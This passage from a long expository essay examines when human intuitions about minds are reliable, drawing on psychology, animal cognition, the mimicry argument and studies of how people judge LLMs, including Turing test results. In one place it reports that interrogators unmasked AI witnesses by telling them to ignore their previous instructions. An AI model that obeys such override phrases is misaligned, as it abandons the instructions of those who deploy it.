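The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heyes accepts that babies inherit some basic tendencies, including a tendency to attend to faces, and her critics accept that conversation helps children mindread. The evidence seems to suggest that sensitivity to agents and goals appears early and is probably inherited, and that much of how people reason about beliefs is learned.

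If that is right, intuitions about minds are themselves partly socially constructed, in Haslanger's causal sense. A judgement that feels like plain observation may depend on which mental states a person's language names and which signs of those states her parents pointed out. The judgement could still be correct, just as answers to long division are correct even though people learn the method from others. But agreement among people who grew up in the same culture is weaker evidence than it looks, since they may all have learned the same mistake, such as the belief shared by some hearing people that deaf people were stupid.

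### Agency and experience

People also distinguish between kinds of mind. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey of more than 2,000 people, who compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot. One question, for example, was whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. There were 18 such capacities, and a form of factor analysis reduced them to two dimensions. *Experience* covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, among others. *Agency* covered self-control, memory, planning and thought. (This is a broader sense of "agency" than in agency detection, where it may mean only that something pursues a goal.)

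Respondents rated ordinary adults high on both agency and experience. They rated babies and dogs high on experience but low on agency, and God the reverse. They gave the robot moderate agency and almost no experience. So people don't place minds on a single scale, even though they often talk about intelligence that way. What they call intelligence seems to belong mostly with agency, and they can credit something with planning and memory without thinking that it feels anything. These ratings don't show whether people keep the two apart when a chatbot talks about its feelings.

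The two dimensions depend partly on the characters and capacities the researchers chose, just as g depends on the choice of tests. The first dimension accounted for 88% of the variation and the second for only 8%. The respondents volunteered through an English-language website. In 2021, Kara Weisman and colleagues published a broader study of about 1,400 adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked questions about people, animals and objects, such as whether beetles get hungry or remember things, and looked at which answers tended to occur together.

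In all five countries, abilities such as remembering and thinking formed a separate category from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. The children, aged 6 to 12, made the same distinction. But social and emotional abilities, such as love and guilt, went with the body in some groups, with the mind in some, and formed a third category in others.

This is roughly what we would expect if people share some starting points and learn the rest locally. The shared division could be inherited, but children everywhere could also learn it from experience, because hunger comes and goes with meals and memory doesn't. The variation is harder to attribute to biology. Two people from different cultures might agree about everything a robot does but disagree about whether recognising sadness shows that it has a heart or only that it is clever.

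### Proper and actual domains

In 1994 the anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced a distinction that helps describe what happens when people apply these intuitions to something new. The *proper domain* of a psychological disposition is what it evolved to handle, and its *actual domain* is everything that now triggers it. Face recognition has real faces as its proper domain, but its actual domain also includes masks, portraits, cartoons and the fronts of cars. According to Andersen, the anthropologist Scott Atran used this distinction to explain why people sometimes detect agents where there are none, since anything that meets the detection system's input conditions, such as moving by itself, will trigger it.

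The actual domain of a disposition can grow even if the people who have it don't change. Sperber noticed that people cause much of this growth deliberately, since mask-makers and cartoonists succeed by producing things that trigger our responses to faces. The film of the triangles is another example. Willard and Russell-Wilks remark that only living things move like that in nature. A disposition to see goals in such movement would therefore rarely have misled anyone before people could make films.

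People also predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works best when the others are similar to them. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of old magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off beautiful women. The artists presumably found the women attractive and didn't consider why a giant insect would.

Until the twentieth century, anything that answered questions in fluent sentences was a person, so nobody needed an intuition that could tell a fluent person from a fluent machine. LLMs now trigger the intuitions that people developed for one another, outside those intuitions' proper domain. Intuitions can still work well there if the signs they rely on go with the same hidden traits, as when people see a cartoon character smile and correctly conclude that the character is happy.

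Sperber's distinction assumes that the disposition evolved, but a version of it also applies to learned skills. If Heyes is right, children acquire their mindreading habits by dealing with human beings, so those habits are suited to human beings even if genes had little to do with it. Learned habits could change faster than inherited ones, though. Natural selection would need many generations to adapt an inherited disposition to talking machines, whereas children who grow up with both people and chatbots might learn different intuitions from their parents'.

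## When is an intuition about a mind reliable?

Strangers can learn something about a person's intelligence from a few minutes of film. Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004), in *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence*, had judges watch 600 people do the same things in 15 short episodes, such as singing a song or building a paper tower. The judges' impressions of intelligence strongly predicted the people's scores on intelligence tests.

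A single episode was a noisy guide. Impressions of the same person in two different episodes correlated at about 0.43, averaged over intelligence and several personality traits. Combining episodes removes much of the noise. If single episodes correlate at r, the average of k episodes should correlate with the average of another k episodes at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This comes to 0.82 for six episodes and 0.92 for fifteen, so most of the improvement comes early. When Borkenau and colleagues used the films to predict how people who knew the participants would describe their personalities, adding episodes again helped, but not much after the sixth.

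Consistent impressions can still be wrong, since a posh accent is present in all 15 episodes and could mislead raters each time. But speech seems to carry most of the useful information. In 1993, Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler reported that strangers' ratings were related to measured intelligence only if the strangers could both see and hear the person.

Knowing someone doesn't necessarily make you better at judging their intelligence. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a study in which acquaintances' ratings correlated with measured intelligence at 0.29, and people's ratings of themselves at 0.32. With a correlation of 0.29, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen people will have the higher test score about 59% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.29)/π, if both measures follow a bell curve), compared with 50% by chance.

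The film judges had some advantages over acquaintances. They saw everyone attempt the same tasks, and the researchers could average the judges' impressions. Acquaintances may also have been rating something other than test performance, so some of the gap between their ratings and the test scores may not be error.

Quick impressions predict other outcomes about as modestly. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a meta-analysis by Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal, who found an average correlation of 0.39 between strangers' brief observations and outcomes such as a teacher's effectiveness. Watching for longer didn't make the predictions more accurate. This is compatible with extra episodes being useful, because you learn less from another minute of the same lesson than from seeing the teacher do something else.

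### Regular cues and feedback

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent much of their careers studying intuition, Klein in experts who were very good at it and Kahneman in cases where it goes wrong, but they mostly agreed when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. The paper describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. This works only if the environment contains signs that reliably go with what the expert is judging, and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

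Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders may have as much experience, but if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, the prices would already have risen.

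Many people who judge minds for a living are more like the traders. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and personnel selectors among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Lewis Goldberg had shown one reason why. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and for each clinician he calculated a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same profile.

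Confidence is a poor guide to which intuitions are skilled. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know the candidates and could foresee how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of insight about the next candidate was as strong as ever. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if the information is flimsy.

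Ordinary life trains some intuitions about minds much better than others. If you think a friend is annoyed, what she says or does will often show within minutes whether you are right. But you may never learn whether she is as clever as you think, since friends rarely see each other's test scores or watch each other attempt the same problem. So someone can be very good at noticing annoyance and mediocre at noticing intelligence, while feeling equally sure about both.

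Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he was predicting. Judgements of intelligence can be self-fulfilling in the same way, as when a village never teaches the girls it considers dull.

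### How a cue loses its value

*Cue validity* is how strongly an observable sign is associated with the hidden trait people take it to show. Suppose 80% of people who are competent at a job explain it clearly, and 10% of people who aren't competent also do. If you initially think someone has a 50% chance of being competent, a clear explanation should raise your estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

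Now suppose a company trains machines to give clear explanations, and 95% of competent machines and 80% of incompetent ones learn to do so. If we put the chance that a machine is competent at 50%, a clear explanation should now raise it to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a sign of competence can become more common among competent machines and still lose nearly all its value as evidence.

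| | Competent ones who show the sign | Others who show it | Chance of competence if it is present | Chance of competence if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Trained machines | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

The last column hardly changes. A machine that can't explain the job clearly probably isn't competent, just as with a person. In this example, training makes a clear explanation useless as evidence of competence, but an unclear one is still almost as good a sign of incompetence as it was before.

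Adding more weak signs doesn't help much. Two independent signs as good as the one in the first row would raise an estimate of 50% to about 98%, but two like the one in the second row would raise it to only 59%. Even 59% may be too high, because a machine's clear wording and confident tone may come from the same training, in which case the second sign adds little to the first. An observer may still feel very sure because the signs fit together well.

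People can also learn to produce signs of intelligence. In an experiment published in 2007, the psychologist Nora Murphy asked some participants to appear intelligent during a conversation. Participants who looked at the other person more while speaking tended to have higher IQs. But those who were trying to seem intelligent could do this more, and strangers who watched the recordings rated them as more intelligent. Such acting is probably limited among people, because it is hard to keep up for years in front of colleagues.

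### The mimicry argument

A sign can lose its value when something copies it. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because birds avoid it too. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, use such cases to define mimicry. A mimic has a visible feature that resembles a feature of something else, the model. The mimic has this feature because of how an observer reacts to the resemblance, and the observer reacts that way because the model's feature indicates something further, such as poison.

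Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to consciousness, meaning whether a system feels or experiences anything. They argue that if a system is a mimic, we can't infer that it is conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in a human. They count LLMs as mimics because the first and largest stage of their training rewards them only for matching human text. If people had written different things about the same world, the models would produce different text. So the best explanation of a model's friendly greeting is that people write such greetings, which doesn't require the model to feel friendly.

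In the cue calculation, mimicry raises the number in the table's second column. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* compares mimicry to a zoo whose keepers care only about delighting naive visitors. A striped, horse-shaped animal is normally a zebra, but in that zoo it could be a mule with painted stripes.

The argument allows that a mimic might be conscious, just as a viceroy might be poisonous too, but somebody would have to show it in another way. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that LLMs are no longer pure mimics, because developers now reward them for correct answers and for completing tasks. They think mimicry still explains why the models' output looks human, but the argument would no longer apply to a system trained mainly by succeeding or failing in the world. *AI and Consciousness* gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players and isn't basically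 a mimic. It learned by playing against itself, and its training strengthened whatever led to wins.

This makes the argument from mimicry weaker against intelligence than against consciousness. Nobody can directly observe whether a machine feels friendly, so its greeting is only indirect evidence. But a machine that finds a correct proof of a new theorem has solved a problem, even if it learned to write by copying people. Mimicry is a good reason to distrust a confident tone or a fluent summary as evidence of ability, but a much weaker reason to distrust an answer that someone has checked.

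Demanding observers can also make a sign useful as evidence again. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way for an organism to act reliably as if it has a long-term memory is to have one. A toy can say "hello" with almost nothing inside it, but a system needs far more to satisfy an expert who can ask it anything for a month. Fewer incompetent systems will pass the harder test, so passing it is better evidence of competence.

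Schwitzgebel and Pober would treat aliens differently from robots, even if both behaved the same way. They assume that at least a thousand species in the observable universe have evolved complex communication and cooperation. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. We should therefore presume that such aliens are conscious unless we find a reason for doubt. We have such a reason with robots that were built to imitate humans.

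*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) rejects this kind of asymmetry. It argues that our confidence in other people's consciousness rests on how they behave and interact with us, so a machine that did equally well in every interaction would deserve the same confidence. On this view, anyone who still treated the machine differently would be relying on a metaphysical commitment from outside the interaction.

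But some of what lies outside an interaction is ordinary evidence. A visitor who has seen the keepers buying paint has good reason to doubt what the stripes show, without needing a metaphysical theory about zebras. Similarly, we know that other people came about in the same way as we did, and that nobody trained them to produce text resembling that of conscious beings. The paper's case is stronger against anyone who says that no behaviour could ever count as evidence of consciousness in a machine. That view would need an argument that Schwitzgebel and Pober don't provide or claim to provide.

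### Does an evolutionary origin discredit an intuition?

If natural selection gave us an intuition because it helped our ancestors to have children, we might wonder why we should expect the intuition to be true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the structure of this worry:

- Causal premise: evolution explains why we have the intuition.
- Epistemic premise: in this matter, evolution is an "off-track" process, meaning one that doesn't track the truth.
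- Conclusion: the intuition doesn't justify the belief.

Every belief has a cause, so the causal premise alone doesn't show that a belief is unjustified. The argument also needs the premise that the cause has no connection with the facts, as when a belief is based on a coin toss. Even when both premises hold, they show only that the belief lacks support, not that it is false.

Philosophers have mostly used the argument against beliefs about value. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Sharon Street turned this kind of observation into a dilemma for anyone who believes values are objective. Either selection favoured ancestors who detected the objective values, an explanation she considers poor science, or it shaped our beliefs about value in ways unrelated to the truth.

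Vavova notes, when setting out the challenge in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, that evolution also shaped our eyes and ears. Hardly anyone concludes that we can't trust them. Kahane accepts the usual explanation that our senses helped our ancestors because they were reliable. Someone who saw a cliff edge where there was one lived longer than someone who didn't.

Many intuitions about minds seem more like eyesight than like beliefs about value, because they are useful only when accurate. Noticing that a man is angry, for example, helps you avoid a fight only if he really is angry. Other intuitions can be useful even when they are usually wrong. The urge to run from a rustle in the grass is weak evidence that a leopard is there, because a false alarm did much less harm than a miss. Intuitions about suffering may also be less trustworthy than intuitions about anger. A hunter gained from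 predicting where a deer would run, but it is harder to see what he gained from accurately judging how much pain it felt.

Debunking arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute, as Kahane points out. Someone might say that we see a mind in a talking machine only because everything that talked in our ancestors' world was a person. But everything they knew that was made of metal or stone was mindless, which could equally explain the intuition that a machine can't think. Selection couldn't correct mistakes about talking machines, so the success of these intuitions with people and rocks is little evidence that either is right about machines.

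Kahane points out that the argument also assumes there is an independent truth that the intuition could get wrong. If intelligence is response-dependent, as Proudfoot thinks Turing believed, people's reactions partly determine who counts as intelligent, and showing where those reactions came from does less to undermine them. The argument is just as strong for questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's reaction, such as whether a machine can diagnose an illness.

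### Unusual cases

The philosopher Edouard Machery has a different objection to intuitions that doesn't depend on their origin. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that judgements about the imaginary cases philosophers discuss are often unreliable. The cases tend to be unusual, they separate things that normally go together, and irrelevant details of the story can influence the answer.

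John Searle's "Chinese room" from 1980 has all these features. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous rulebook. People give him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. Most readers feel that he doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer can't understand a language merely by running a program. But in ordinary life fluent answers and understanding go together, and nobody has ever seen a rulebook that could do this. The story also draws attention to the man, although the rulebook is also part of the system that produces the answers.

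One reply is that unfamiliar cases can still be easy to judge. You can tell at once whether a sentence you have never seen before is grammatical. Some judgements about unusual cases are also more stable than Machery's argument suggests. He and his colleagues asked people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States about characters whose beliefs were true only by luck, such as someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. In all four countries, most people agreed that such a character doesn't really know.

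The reply works when a new case contains the signs we usually rely on and they still indicate what they usually do. It works for the stopped clock because clocks are ordinary objects and people have experience of lucky guesses. It works much less well for the Chinese room. The room gives sensible answers, which usually indicate understanding, but the reader has to decide whether they do here, and our experience with people doesn't answer that question.

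### Horses, dogs and apes

People had to judge minds unlike their own long before computers existed. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When his owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him for a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. In 1904, a committee that included a circus manager investigated and found no trickery.

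The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers. Hans, who was usually right, now nearly always got them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when it reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened. Von Osten had apparently been as surprised by his horse as everyone else.

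A person who keeps giving the right answers to sums can almost certainly add, but Hans had another way of getting them. The circus manager knew the signs that trainers use on purpose, but he had no practice with signals that people didn't know they were giving. The audience also overlooked Hans's talent for reading movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them.

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against such mistakes. *Morgan's canon* says that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate. Tony used to push his head through the railings at random, until he happened to lift the latch with it, and over the following weeks he gradually got quicker at opening the gate. A passer-by who hadn't seen him learn might have thought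 that he understood latches.

Scientists have often treated Morgan's canon as a ban on mentioning animals' minds whenever a simpler explanation is available. Curry argues in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief* that this is a misreading, and that Morgan wanted researchers to choose the least mentalistic *fair* interpretation of what an animal does. Researchers who follow such a ban will rarely credit an animal with an ability it lacks, but they may often miss abilities it has.

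The primatologist Frans de Waal called this second error *anthropodenial*, the refusal in advance to accept that animals share characteristics with humans. Chimpanzees sometimes kiss and embrace after a fight, and de Waal saw no reason to avoid calling this reconciliation. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, so if they do similar things in similar circumstances, he thought, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are involved. This is a good argument about apes, but it weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. It applies much less to a *Portia* spider, for example, and not at all to a system that shares no ancestors with us.

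Animals have also failed tests for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Gibbons did badly at problems that required them to pull in food with a string. In the 1960s, Benjamin Beck noticed that their long, hooked fingers couldn't easily pick up a string lying flat on the floor. When he raised the strings to shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problems.

A fair test of a mind also needs a fair comparison with humans. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner describes *anthropofabulation*, the bias of judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans do. For example, a sceptic might deny that a chimpanzee understands what others see because it relies on where their eyes are pointing, even though people usually rely on that too. Morgan's canon doesn't prevent this mistake, because it applies only to the animal. Buckner therefore adds a principle from David Hume,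 that when people and animals do the same thing, we should explain it in the same way. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he finds the same bias in research on artificial neural networks, where critics examine the machine's performance carefully but pay little attention to how researchers chose and scored the human performance they compare it with.

Comparisons can also make humans look worse than they are. In 2007, researchers in Kyoto reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second. But Ayumu had practised much more than the students, and other researchers later found that people given enough practice did about as well as he had.

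## Where does trusting intuition mislead about AI systems?

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a user typed, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and put the result into a stock phrase. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She may have wanted privacy, as people do when writing a diary, so her request doesn't prove that she thought ELIZA understood her. But Weizenbaum found such reactions alarming. Researchers now call the tendency to see understanding in simple programs the *ELIZA effect*.

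LLMs can do far more than ELIZA could, so people who credit them with ability are often right. They go wrong when they rely on a connection that holds in people but not in LLMs. They may take fluent wording as a sign of competence, assume a model with one skill also has the skills that accompany it in people, or treat a model's description of itself as an account of how it works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people also act on what AI systems suggest, which makes these mistakes more harmful than most anthropomorphism.

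### Passing for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. They took turns as interrogator and human witness in 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

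Each LLM received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. The *persona* prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Persona prompt | Length of game | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
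| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human more often than they picked the real person. Guessing would have produced an even split. Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute games as a separate experiment with 205 online workers, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

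A machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people are like. A student who types carefully and answers formally may not fit that idea well. The human witnesses also weren't told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been.

Interrogators relied mostly on social cues. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by style, such as a typo, and next most often by the flow of the conversation. Some said they could just tell. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because LLMs have plenty of human writing about love and the weather to imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed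 something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI would know.

Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, and the ELIZA effect doesn't fully explain this. Some thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, apparently because they were comparing it with the polite assistants they knew.

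Other experiments have given different results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, so their result may reflect the model or its prompt as much as the stricter rules. People can also sometimes spot machines in simpler games. In *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players chatted one-on-one for two minutes. They correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot 68% of the time, and 60% of the time when it was a bot. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken conversations, human judges were right about 73% of the time.

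A pass also means less in a small study, because passing usually requires only that interrogators do no better than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an LLM passed in Finland, in an experiment that 36 people completed. With one final verdict from each person, any score from about 33% to 67% correct is compatible with guessing (50% ± 1/√36). Judges who could spot the machine 60% of the time would usually seem to be guessing. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because it was significantly above chance.

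Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He is probably right, since the winning models played a teenager who didn't know very much. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of abilities that few interrogators tested.

### Clear answers and long answers

An LLM's clear writing doesn't prove that it has thought clearly. *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that people now assume it does, reversing the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that "what is dimly said is dimly thought". Even if every muddled explanation came from a muddled thinker, clear ones could come from anyone, including a machine trained to write clearly.

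In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell whether an LLM's answer is right. They showed participants answers and explanations from models such as GPT-3.5 and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though answers with longer explanations were no more accurate.

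The length of a person's explanation is a reasonable cue to how much they know. Someone who can talk for five minutes about why a bridge fell down probably knows more about bridges than someone who runs out after one sentence, because inventing that much plausible detail takes effort. An LLM can easily produce the extra detail whether or not its answer is right.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The probabilities an LLM assigns to possible answers predicted its accuracy better than participants' impressions did. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match those probabilities, expressing doubt where the probability was low, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that people can interpret expressions of doubt well enough when they match the model's probabilities, and that much of the problem lay in the models' uniformly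 confident wording.

### One skill without the others

People make many assumptions about which abilities go together. For example, a person who can convincingly play a shy 19-year-old could normally also work out that doing so would help her pass for human. GPT-4.5 could play the character but seems to have been bad at working out that it should, because it won only 36% of its games when the prompt gave it the goal without the character.

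In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave people and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. People failed the hard problems much more often than the easy ones, while ChatGPT failed about one in five at every level of difficulty.

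Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's results. The participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They made some allowance for its being a machine. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for people, their predictions for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, while a separate group's predictions for a random person fell by about 7.

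Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's results as they would a pupil's. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy. This was a mistake, because ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more predictive of its other results than its failures on hard ones. The same reasoning is sensible with pupils, because a child who can't add fractions probably can't solve equations either.

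How hard people find a question is sometimes more informative. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested several families of LLMs and found that questions people consider easy do tend to be easier for the models too. But even after the models were made larger and trained to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions on which users could count on them to be right. These changes also made the models less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which human checkers often overlooked when the question was difficult.

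All of these models are now old. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes with coffee mugs show that some failures on easy questions persisted into 2026, but it answered the great majority of that test's questions correctly. Today, a user who assumes that an LLM can do a simple sum will be wrong much less often than Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were. The remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

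Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do well may decide that it can do all mathematics. If she then asks it the same number of questions in each of the three areas, it will get a third of them wrong. She trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes for her.

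Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, covering 79 tasks in subjects from mathematics to law. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

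Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these revisions and compared its predictions with the results of eight LLMs. People's expectations matched GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can place too much confidence in large models when mistakes have serious consequences.

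That conclusion rests on a small difference in scores. With such a heavy penalty, the score is roughly the average probability people would give to a model being wrong on the questions it gets wrong. It was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model that scored best. So people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 also makes fewer mistakes. The result is better evidence that people can't tell where either model will fail than that GPT-4 misleads them more.

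Even when an AI system succeeds at a task, it may fail the next time it attempts the same one. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated twelve models for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several models were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on another run. If a model fails one run in three, two out of three people who try it once will think it is perfect. A human examiner who marks one set of papers perfectly is very unlikely to fail completely on the next.

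People make similar assumptions about memory, expecting an LLM to remember some of Monday's conversation on Tuesday, as a colleague would. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that using an LLM doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training. The model can draw on Monday's conversation only if the product built around it stores the text and supplies it again. Users who don't know this may think they have taught a model something when they haven't, or assume that nothing is kept when the company has stored the whole conversation. People also project human preferences onto models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's.

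### When a strange mistake puts people off

The same habits can make people underestimate a system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where in the car to install a car seat when a user asks which brand to buy. The other half saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as a recommendation for baby food.

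The strange mistakes reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's ability 80% more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an error, because parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as very useful.

The parents were wrong about Dewey, but their inference may have been reasonable. Even good chatbots can make strange mistakes, but if they make fewer than bad ones do, then a mistake like recommending baby food is evidence against a chatbot. The experiment doesn't compare Dewey with worse chatbots, so it can't rule this out. The parents' more obvious mistake was to draw conclusions from a few failures that the researchers had picked out for them.

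### Attributing consciousness

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 people in the United States about whether ChatGPT can have experiences. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it could. This is surprising, because people in the 2007 survey of 13 characters attributed little experience to a robot, although that robot didn't talk to them about its feelings.

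The two-thirds figure counts Americans who see some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, not only those who think it is. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, about one in five US adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI with subjective experience already existed. The median answers were 5% for the public and 1% for the researchers. For 2034, the medians were 30% and 25%. Someone who answers 5% would also say that there is some possibility, so these surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest.

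We can't simply count these answers as mistakes, because nobody can check them as Dreyfuss and Raux checked predictions about mathematics, but we can examine the reasons behind them. If a user thinks a chatbot is sad because it writes like a sad person, the mimicry argument applies, since an LLM would learn to write that way whether or not it felt anything. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls this the "language user" illusion, in which people confuse a model of language with the people who use language. Lin also claims that LLMs have no minds at all, which requires a separate argument.

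A company can also change people's intuitions about a model's mind by describing the model differently, without changing the model itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing models as companions had this effect.

People seem to separate consciousness from intelligence when they decide whether to take an AI's advice. In an experiment that Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming published in 2025, 410 people rated an LLM's mental capacities and then made decisions they could revise after seeing its advice. Those who considered it more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it, including emotions, followed its advice slightly less. So someone may wrongly think that a chatbot is fond of her, or trust its arithmetic too much, without making the other mistake.

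### How a model says it adds

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model's internal workings out of parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts led to the answer. They then changed some of those parts in the original model to check that the answer changed as expected.

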